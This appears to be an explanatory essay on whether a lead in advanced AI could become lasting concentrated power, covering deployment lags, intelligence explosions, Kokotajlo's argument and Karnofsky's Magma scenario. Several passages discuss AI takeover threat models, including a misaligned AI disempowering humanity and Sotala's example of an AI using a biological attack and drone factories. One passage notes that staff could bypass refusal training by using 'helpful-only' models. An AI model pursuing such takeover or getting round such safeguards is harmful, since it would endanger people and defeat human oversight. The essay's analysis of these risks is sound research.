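# How a lead in highly capable AI could turn into concentrated power after deployment

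## The question: does a lead in AI fade or become lasting power?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. The lead developer is whichever company or state project is ahead at a given time. Leads in technology usually fade because competitors study the product, hire the people who made it, and soon sell something similar. People disagree about whether a lead in AI would fade in the same way. A highly capable system could help its owner build the next one and earn very large sums in the meantime. A developer that alone had this help might turn a lead of a few months into lasting power.

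Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion partly along this line. What they call the dominance doctrine holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work and may concentrate wealth severely, but it gives nobody the means to prevail over all others. (Their remaining group expects humans to lose control of such systems altogether, in which case it hardly matters which humans were ahead.)

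### Inside the company first

Deployment means putting an AI system to work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. External deployment serves customers or the public, and it tends to come later. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model just as capable. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney), OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 but for months held back another model that had reached gold-medal level in mathematics.

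Some of this delay is for testing. Stix and colleagues also see reasons for a developer to keep its best system to itself for longer. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour such a company employs, so a system able to do their work could be worth more to the company than any licence fees it would earn. Selling access also lets competitors use the system to catch up. These arguments are about incentives, and there is little evidence of what companies actually do because they disclose little. For now, competition still leads to frequent public releases.

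The version of a system that a company uses internally may also be stronger than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies restrict public models with refusal training and content filters, while their own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to read private code or start training runs. Outsiders see none of this, because internal use produces no customer complaints, press coverage or independent tests. A company can therefore have a lead, and benefit from it, before anyone else knows about it.

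### The deployment window

The deployment window is the time between the leader's first use of a highly capable AI and the point at which others have comparable systems. Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos and Fable models in 2026 is a recent example. The window's length depends on how fast rivals catch up, which depends on diffusion, the spread of technology from leader to followers through trade, imitation, publication, staff moves and theft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that even someone who publishes an idea freely has an effective monopoly on it for a while, because copying takes time and effort. A rival that learns the method still needs the chips, and Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing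 capacity.

The best public evidence on catching up concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days these models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at about 4.4 months. The lag is longer for hacking and related skills, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the top open-weight model matches closed models from at least half a year earlier. So a leader may have several advantages at once and lose some sooner than others.

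These figures could understate the window because they measure the time between public releases and leave out any internal use before the leader's release. A period of internal use as long as GPT-4's would roughly triple Raschka's 93 days. The figures could also overstate the window, because open-weight models are not the leader's closest competition. The top four models on the index Mozilla used in September 2026 were all closed, and a rival company may have an unreleased system. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between their internal systems.

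### Why a lead of months could matter more later

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. Mozilla used data on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a leader's systems can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as a follower 4.4 months behind can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the factor would be about 21.

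Progress might speed up that much through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software and AI progress accelerates as a result. Better software yields more capable AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and they improve the software again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a rough calculation for research in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them rises 2.5-fold and their efficiency tenfold. While AI contributes little to research, this growth barely increases total research effort. But once AI contributes as much as humans do, total effort would rise about thirteenfold in the following year if the trends held. The essay concludes that a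 century of technological progress could happen in a decade.

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises in this way. An economy that grows at a steady 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The philosopher Toby Ord is sceptical. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he describes AI-assisted research as a gradual loop in which thousands of people and AI systems work together, and he doubts that writing code is the bottleneck. Research also requires deciding which experiments to run and noticing which conceptual problems matter. Even if AI could do all of this, progress might level off. Much of the disagreement about lasting power is over whether he is right. If he is, a few months' lead remains a modest gap in ability. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, holds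 instead that whoever automates AI research first, even by a small margin, pulls away for good. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* raises a middle possibility, in which rivals may start intelligence explosions of their own soon after the leader. The result would then depend on how far behind they were and how big the leader's first jump was.

### World domination, or many powers

Bostrom named the extreme form of a lasting lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A decisive strategic advantage, as *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes him, is "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". That is a high bar, and it moves with the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating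 others may demand much more than being able to destroy them. (RAND, an American research organisation, has an economic counterpart, decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower cannot restore balance.)

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could set up a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In the 2017 paper, Bostrom therefore treats the rise of a singleton and the capture of the future by a small group as separate risks, and one could welcome a singleton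 while opposing the capture. When one state among many goes wrong, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it and better ideas can come in from abroad. A bad singleton is so dangerous because it leaves no independent states to make these remedies possible.

Others expect many powers to remain. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarizes their argument before disputing it. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, so AI should arrive more like the Industrial Revolution, through continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. This kind of continuous transition, spread over years, is called a soft takeoff. Some other project would always be only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions would form against whoever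 was in front. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* agrees that a soft takeoff makes domination less likely, because several projects would be improving rapidly at once. It adds that even a brilliant weapon design needs physical experiments and has to work alongside existing forces.

The size of the world economy also makes it harder for a lead to become lasting power. According to 80,000 Hours, no company now earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's post on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still have only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to seize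 theirs. The case that a lead will fade is strong when the leader grows at an ordinary pace, but Christiano did not extend it to very fast change that takes the world by surprise. He allowed that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if the world abruptly discovered that AI research capacity was worth more than almost anything else.

### Being able to dominate and wanting to

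A leader capable of dominance may not intend to pursue it. In Bostrom's usage, an actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to exploit it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* prefers to combine capacity and intent, because an option an actor would never take hardly counts as an advantage. Its example is a weapon that kills 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might be willing to use but a democracy would not. It still seems worth separating the two, because they depend on different things. Rivals and chip shortages limit capacity, while intent depends on conscience, law and fear of failure. A new president or chief executive can also change intent without changing capacity.

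People who could gamble for everything often hold back. Few would stake all their capital on an even chance of doubling it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many such restraints would not apply to an artificial system. They also weaken in humans when an advantage is about to end. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, stresses the incentive to use a temporary advantage before rivals gain it too. The spread of AI capabilities to rivals may therefore shorten a lead and, by doing so, tempt the leader to act.

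### Who ends up with power, and how

Discussions of AI and power often conflate who ends up with power and how they get it. The holder might be a company, a few people inside that company, a government or a bloc of countries. The means might be economic growth, other people's dependence on the leader's systems, capture of political institutions, or force. Almost any of these holders could use any of these means, and the holder can change along the way. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company automates AI research in 2029, and a government worried about China puts all the country's AI development under one council. The state has formal control, but the council runs on the company's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, without a coup, the executives of two firms are steering its decisions.

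The worry that a few insiders might gain power at the expense of their own organisation is fairly new. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. AI workers could remove that need, and with it the need to persuade anyone that the undertaking is acceptable.

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They call a gain in power extreme only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A very rich AI company meets at most the first condition. 80,000 Hours calls power concentration extreme only when a small number of people make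 all the important decisions about the future, so even a successful coup in a powerful country would be only a step towards it.

Most expectations about a lead in AI follow one of four broad trajectories:

- The lead fades. Rivals obtain comparable systems before the leader has gained anything it can keep.
- The leader gains gradually. Each advantage pays for the next, or customers and governments come to depend on the leader's systems, and no single step looks like a seizure of power.
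- A group seizes power quickly. It might do so through an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate takeover by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters.
- Outsiders take control of the lead. A government may commandeer the project, or hackers may break into its systems, and the power then goes to someone who was never ahead in research.

Four questions help to tell such cases apart, including the eight that follow: who gains power, by what mechanism, how fast, and what could stop it. Speed affects what can stop it, because courts, elections and rival coalitions take time to work.

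## Kokotajlo's argument that gradual progress can still produce a dominant leader

In a 2019 post that AI Impacts republished, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, put the chance at 30% or more that one project would at some point be able to take over the world, even if AI progress stayed gradual. He was disputing a reason people often find such a "soft takeoff" reassuring, which is that if AI improves gradually in many places at once, someone will always be close behind the leader. He treated whether the project would try to take over as a separate question, and he worried less about human conquerors than about an AI that did not share its makers' aims. In 2021 he withdrew a central step of the argument.

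Kokotajlo was responding to the view that no project can out-invent the rest of the world combined. Supporters of this view often cited Paul Christiano. Kokotajlo had heard Christiano predict a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and he accepted that prediction and based his argument on it.

### What thirty years of technology was worth

Kokotajlo begins with war, claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He compares armies across time using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of games. He guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also says that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning roughly that one new ship could defeat all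 the old ones together. No state conquered the world this way because none was ever 30 years ahead of everyone else. A few leading powers always kept one another in check.

He then adjusts those 30 years for the faster progress Christiano predicts. If technology advances ten times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress takes three years. At a hundred times the speed, it takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years should then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

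| Speed compared with the Industrial Revolution | Lead equal to 30 years of industrial progress | Industrial progress equal to a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years |
| 30 times | 1 year | 15 years |
| 60 times | 6 months | 30 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 50 years |

Kokotajlo values a hypothetical six-month lead at 15 to 150 industrial years, but this is an arithmetic error, since the speeds he assumes give 5 to 50. Six months is therefore enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. For a lead of 93 days, the lag Raschka measured for open-weight models, progress would have to be almost 120 times as fast.

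### Hoarding, leaks and money

In Kokotajlo's simple model of how one project could get far ahead, each project makes innovations and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose that 1,000 innovations are public, the leader has 50 secret ones and its closest rival has 40. The leader can use 1,050 and the rival 1,040, even though the rest of the world invents far more than the leader does. To stay ahead, the leader only has to hoard more than any single competitor. If having more innovations also helps a project find new ones faster, the gap grows.

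Competitors can learn a leader's secrets through leaks, spying and products they can copy. Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's. A secret that now takes three years to get out might still take about three years, and by then the leader could have made decades' worth of progress. He says he has little confidence in this and notes that AI could make spying easier. Spies and entrepreneurs smuggled early industrial technology out of Britain despite its efforts to stop them, but he argues that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

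A project that hoards its inventions also needs money, and Kokotajlo thinks investors or a government could fund a leading project for about five years. He notes that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. In the scenario he sketches, the top companies "go quiet" early on. The leader starts a year ahead, loses half of that lead to leaks, spying and sales, and still ends up far enough ahead to have a reasonable chance of being able to dominate. The power would go to whoever controlled the project, or to the AI itself.

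### Fuel, size and trade

In one of several good objections to the post, a reader argued that the German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would soon have stopped moving, because Germany depended on imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied and lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to finish a conquest. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the industry there. The reader answered that this industry could not have produced enough fuel or good enough steel, so the tanks would have won every battle until they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. The objection also applies to AI, because a leader in software may rely on chips, electricity and factories that belong to others.

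Another objection was that AI projects are far smaller than the great powers of 1910. Those powers were already a large part of the world, so 30 years of extra technology might have been enough for one of them to dominate the rest. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to conquest. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, and he ruled the country three years later.

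Christiano argued that a company that sells the use of its inventions can spend the money on further inventions, while one that hoards them has less to spend on chips and falls behind. If AI makes the whole economy grow very fast, even rich backers of a secretive project will soon be poor compared with the owners of companies that sell. But Kokotajlo welcomed the suggestion that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Developers of closed AI models now earn their revenue in much this way. Kokotajlo added that a government could pay for a secret project out of taxes, so the project's budget would grow with the economy.

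Rivals might also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be hard, because AI progress comes largely from a few gifted people talking face to face. Christiano gives more weight to computing power, energy and data, which a large coalition would have plenty of. Secrecy favours the leader, because one company can keep secrets more easily than a coalition spanning half the world can.

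### The mistake Kokotajlo found

None of these objections identified the step that Kokotajlo later gave up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to catch up.

Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. Now suppose the pace of discovery rises tenfold, mostly through public research that both can use. The rival then gains 300 ideas a year and covers the same 90 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas. Kokotajlo had assumed that a lead of a length that is ordinary today could last into the faster period, which in this example would require the leader to find another 810 secret ideas.

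He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If every project hoards everything, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

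The same correction applies to the earlier calculation with Mozilla's figures, in which a 4.4-month lag became a 21-fold gap in task length once the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to one month. That calculation held the lag fixed. If faster progress came equally to everyone, the lag would shrink to 0.8 months and the gap would stay at a factor of 1.74. The gap would be closer to 21-fold the more of the leader's progress is its own and stays secret.

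Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in such a fast period, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. He gave up the claim that such a lead would probably last. He said his core claim survived, but that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that a decisive advantage is harder for anyone to gain the more widely progress is spread.

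Kokotajlo thinks that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to become dominant. A leader also attracts talent and investment, gathers data from its users and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had pictured a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting the United States. This version of his case is stronger because the company needs a lead only in persuasion and politics, and only until it controls the government's power.

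### An advantage in one skill

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argued in 2016 that a lead in only a few skills might be enough. He asked which skills an AI would need for domination, and how good it would have to be at each. Bostrom's readers had tended to assume a hard takeoff, in which an AI quickly becomes vastly superhuman at everything. In Sotala's example, an AI that is better at biological attack than humanity is at defence, and moderately good at logistics and production, could devastate society and rebuild with drone factories it had bought legally.

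Attack may be easier than defence, since an attacker has to succeed only once. If so, a small edge in one crucial skill could decide the outcome. But the attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards, and an AI that runs on electricity from human-operated power plants would lose that electricity if it destroyed them. The attacker also needs weapons that spare its own side.

These conditions constrain human leaders more, because they catch diseases and depend on the same economy as their victims. Sotala's reasoning applies better to hacking, where attackers can choose their targets and where Barry found open-weight models at least half a year behind. It also avoids Kokotajlo's mistake, because a single attack does not require a years-long lead. But Sotala quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who observed that society has mostly won so far because attackers could not do enough damage to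 bring down the whole system.

### Does AI speed up the leader's research?

In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a lead lasts if the leader's research speeds up more than everyone else's. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the simpler question of whether AI speeds up AI research at all.

The evaluation organisation METR tracks what models can do by their time horizon, a measure of task length like the one Mozilla used. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled human eight hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with computer-checkable answers. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast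 and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also do worse when the work calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of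 the results useful. This poses a difficulty for the idea of a runaway leader, because the leader's advantage in Kokotajlo's model consists of ideas that nobody else has.

Time horizons measure abilities, which a company may not turn into faster research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* examines how the company's work gets done, and estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means roughly that the AI did most of the work from high-level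 instructions while people supervised. No task reached full autonomy. Anthropic's own model did the grading, and Claude's share of the work could rise without research getting any faster.

To estimate the pace of progress, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

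Doubling overall progress would take a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so methods alone would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its previous trend, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because easy discoveries also run out sooner, Cotra estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Thomas Kwa of METR is more cautious about faster coding, which helps little if other parts of research limit the pace.

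A speed-up at one company widens its lead only if its rivals speed up less. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from about 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which might suggest that Anthropic is increasing its lead. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's internal models, so public releases provide little evidence either way.

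There is better evidence of hoarding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help competitors move faster. It evidently believes it knows things its rivals do not, but outsiders cannot tell how long those rivals would need to discover them.

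## Karnofsky's scenario of a leading company deciding how to deploy

In *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagines a well-meaning company that is ahead of everyone else and has to decide how and when to deploy its AI. He worries mainly about AI escaping human control and discusses the company's own power only briefly, though much of his advice would increase that power.

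A nearcast answers questions about advanced AI by assuming that the AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, but he finds it easier to think through one concrete situation first and then ask how reality might differ.

### Magma and IAIA

The company, Magma, has good reason to believe that within a year it can build transformative AI, by which Karnofsky means systems that could do everything humans do to advance science and technology. Magma can spend an extra 6 to 24 months on safety before a competitor is likely to deploy anything comparable. Karnofsky took the name from an earlier analysis by Ajeya Cotra, and other writers have since used it, as in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*.

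The other main actor is IAIA, an imaginary International AI Agency named after the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog. It tracks projects that might build transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. Karnofsky imagines that its strength would come mostly from its reputation, with governments following its recommendations by default. METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic resemble the weakest version, in which a nonprofit inspects a company with the company's permission.

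Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both do what is best for humanity and trust each other. He does this to bring out as many useful strategies as possible, and he admits that real relations might be less friendly. But the assumption sets aside the question of the leader's intentions. In *Success without dignity*, he acknowledges that his success stories rely on a leading company and a monitoring body making many good choices. (He thinks humanity has some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without them.)

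### Racing through a minefield

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky describes two dangers facing Magma, the leading company. Action risk is the chance that Magma's own AI has goals nobody intended and disempowers humanity. Inaction risk is the chance that someone less careful deploys such a system while Magma holds back.

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Karnofsky compares AI developers to runners who all want to be in front. Anyone who runs too fast may step on a mine, and a single mine could endanger everyone. Careful runners have to go slowly enough to avoid the mines but fast enough that reckless ones cannot overpower them.

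Magma's decision therefore depends heavily on how close its rivals are to deploying. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of its AI causing a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, while a rival's system would have a 20% chance of causing one, which Magma could prevent by deploying now. Waiting is then safer only if the chance of a rival deploying that month is below about 11%, so Magma should wait if it puts that chance at 5% but deploy if it puts it at 20%. Magma has to guess because it cannot see its rivals' internal systems, and Karnofsky warns that any developer will be tempted to think its own systems safer than everyone else's.

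Such guesses can produce a race that nobody wants. In one of his examples, two companies would both prefer to move slowly, but each fears that the other will get there first and be less careful. Better information or a deal could slow both down. But in July 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, Karnofsky told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he rejected the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers want to go fast, reassuring them about their rivals will not do much to slow them down.

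### Phase 1: Magma has no safe transformative AI

Phase 1 lasts until Magma has transformative AI that is reliably aligned, meaning it behaves as its makers intend. Magma's main task is to wait and work on safety. It must also guard its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them has in effect stolen the system.

Magma can also make deals with competitors, from sharing information to a full merger. If rivals owned shares in Magma, they would profit from its success and have less reason to race. Karnofsky thinks such deals might become easier once Magma is clearly ahead, since companies now disagree about which of them will matter most. But a merger would remove competitors that might have kept Magma in check, and even looser cooperation could break antitrust law.

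Karnofsky recommends that Magma share information selectively by publishing safety methods and evidence of danger, telling only cautious developers about some of its results, and keeping its weights secret. These categories overlap, because a demonstration that an AI is dangerous also shows rivals what AI can do. Karnofsky also leaves open how to decide which developers count as cautious, and if Magma decides, it can choose its own competitors.

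Meanwhile, IAIA inspects projects and puts pressure on careless ones. It might persuade the owners of large data centres to favour the developers it endorses. Karnofsky also speculates about chips that would let outsiders monitor their use or even switch them off.

### Phase 2: Magma has safe AI, but dangerous projects remain

In Phase 2, Magma has a powerful AI system it can trust, but less cautious developers may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma can now use its AI defensively, to find and repair security holes before a hostile system exploits them and to search the data Magma holds for signs of such systems. Ordinary commercial products help too, because a dangerous AI would have to compete with them to earn money or gain influence.

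Karnofsky presents Magma's options mainly as safety measures, but each of them also affects who has power:

| Magma's choice | Effect on Magma's power | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Earns nothing from the new system, though internal use may still extend its lead | They have time to catch up but learn little |
| Deploy defensively | Its systems become part of other organisations' security | Reckless projects gain less, but everyone sees what is possible |
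| Sell products | Gains revenue, data and dependent customers | They can study the products and have a richer prize to chase |
| Share safety methods | Loses some of its lead if the methods also make AI more capable | Caution costs them less |
| License only to states that accept inspection | Can help decide which countries benefit | Compliance pays, but excluded states have more reason to build their own AI |
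| Help governments enforce limits | Gains official backing but may lose its independence | Some stop, while others speed up or attempt sabotage |

Karnofsky hopes that cautious companies will release safe AI first, that people will adopt it widely because they trust it, and that the companies will use the resulting resources to build better systems. This cycle would keep cautious companies ahead of reckless ones. It could also make a temporary lead last, and a company with worse motives could follow the same plan.

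The plan might fail if safety methods that work at first stop working on stronger systems, or if reckless developers invest more. It might also fail if attack is so much easier than defence that dangerous AI does catastrophic damage even when safe AI has several times the resources. In that case, staying ahead would not be enough for Magma, and someone would have to stop almost every dangerous deployment in the world.

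IAIA might then urge governments to suppress AI development, if necessary with cyberattacks or the threat of military force. Magma's AI could help by inventing new weapons and means of surveillance and persuasion. Karnofsky can imagine a case for deploying an AI that might cause a catastrophe, if rivals were about to deploy a more dangerous one. He calls this a true last resort, partly because people tend to believe the world is better off if they act first.

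### Phase 3: the remaining danger is other people

Phase 3 begins once there is very little risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI. The main danger is then the aims of the people using powerful systems, since the systems do what their users want. Karnofsky expects some people and governments may try to seize power, and several might have a credible chance of lasting world dominance. He suggests that in such a contest, Magma might help a beneficial coalition "gain (or solidify) its dominance of global affairs" and lobby it to govern well. IAIA might instead try to broker a peaceful settlement that leaves different actors in charge of different parts of the world.

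He returns to the subject in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, which lists power imbalances among the issues that could have lasting effects on the future. AI could speed up science so much that some countries or coalitions become enormously powerful. But he gives priority to misalignment, because it hardly matters who was strongest if AI defeats all of humanity. *Alignment is not all you need* likewise treats the distribution of power as a problem that would remain after developers learned to build safe AI. The problem with addressing misalignment before power is that Magma's choices in Phases 1 and 2 largely determine who is powerful when Phase 3 begins.

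### Limits on what Magma may do

Karnofsky sets limits. By default, he wants the same governments to keep overseeing the same populations, and he thinks any improvement on this is a task for the whole world, not for Magma. When AI helps to enforce rules on other developers, he thinks Magma should work with an appropriate government or international body, ideally under existing regulations. He concedes that this use "brings many concerns of its own". These limits are in tension with his suggestion that Magma might help a coalition to dominate the world.

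He would also like developers to build AI that refuses to help with crimes or with excessive gains in power. What it refuses could depend on the user, just as the weapons a person may buy depend on a background check. But he has no settled answer on who should set these limits. Magma's staff might also get around them by using a "helpful-only" version of its AI.

Ordinary company law can also discourage caution, because shareholders could sue a standard corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous AI. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to have boards that can put humanity's interests first. Such a board would free Magma's executives from some of the pressure to make money, but it would also weaken one of the few outside constraints on them, unless somebody other than shareholders could remove the executives.

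### The dilemma between restricting and sharing

Magma can keep its AI to itself and try to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. To do this well, it needs a lasting lead, knowledge of what other developers are doing and some way to make them stop. An actor with all three has much of what it would need to dominate its competitors for reasons other than safety. Safety seems to require more of this control the easier attack is compared with defence.

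Magma can instead share early, which spreads the benefits and leaves more actors able to resist it, but shortens its lead. If the leader in Kokotajlo's example published 60 of its 90 secret ideas, its three-year lead would fall to one year, and the published ideas would help reckless developers as much as careful ones. Karnofsky doesn't estimate how much lead Magma needs or how much it can safely give away.

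Karnofsky's compromise is selective sharing, which may well be the best option available. But it works only if Magma or IAIA chooses the recipients fairly, and Magma has an interest in the outcome. Karnofsky also doesn't explain how Magma would give up its advantages once the danger had passed. A fixed end date, or a requirement that several governments approve each extension, would let Magma act in an emergency without keeping emergency powers permanently. Such a rule would have to be agreed on before Magma became strong enough to refuse it.

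### Lifland and Siegmann's alternative

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, who wrote a detailed response to Karnofsky's work on aligning Magma's AI, question whether the leading company should be the one to deploy. They propose that the leading developers agree to deploy whichever AI proves best aligned, no matter who built it. They think Karnofsky would probably not object.

Lifland and Siegmann's argument depends on the role of luck in whether an AI turns out to be aligned. Suppose Magma, which has spent more on safety, has a 10% chance of producing a fully aligned AI, and its competitor has a 4% chance. With a perfect test, Magma would discover in 90% of cases that its own AI was not fully aligned, and the competitor's untested system would then be more likely to be aligned. Real tests are less conclusive, but Lifland and Siegmann still think Magma would prefer its competitor's AI more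 than half the time. If they are right, being ahead gives a company a weaker claim to deploy first than it might suppose. The agreement would still leave a small group of companies in charge, and Lifland and Siegmann note that it might not be feasible if it led less cautious developers to speed up.

It could also take too long. Their rough guess is that helping other developers with safety and negotiating such agreements would take between one month and three years, even if things went unusually well, and Magma has two years at most. They also wonder whether a window of 6 to 24 months is realistic. If developers had more time, they might manage to cooperate, and if they had less, they might compete fiercely and steal one another's secrets, so a window of that length could be rare.

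Siegmann gives Magma a 56% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Lifland gives it 25%. Lifland doubts that Magma could hold off dangerous AI for more than a few extra years, because he expects attackers to have the advantage. In his view, Magma might gather exceptional power to make the world safe and still fail.

### What has changed by 2026

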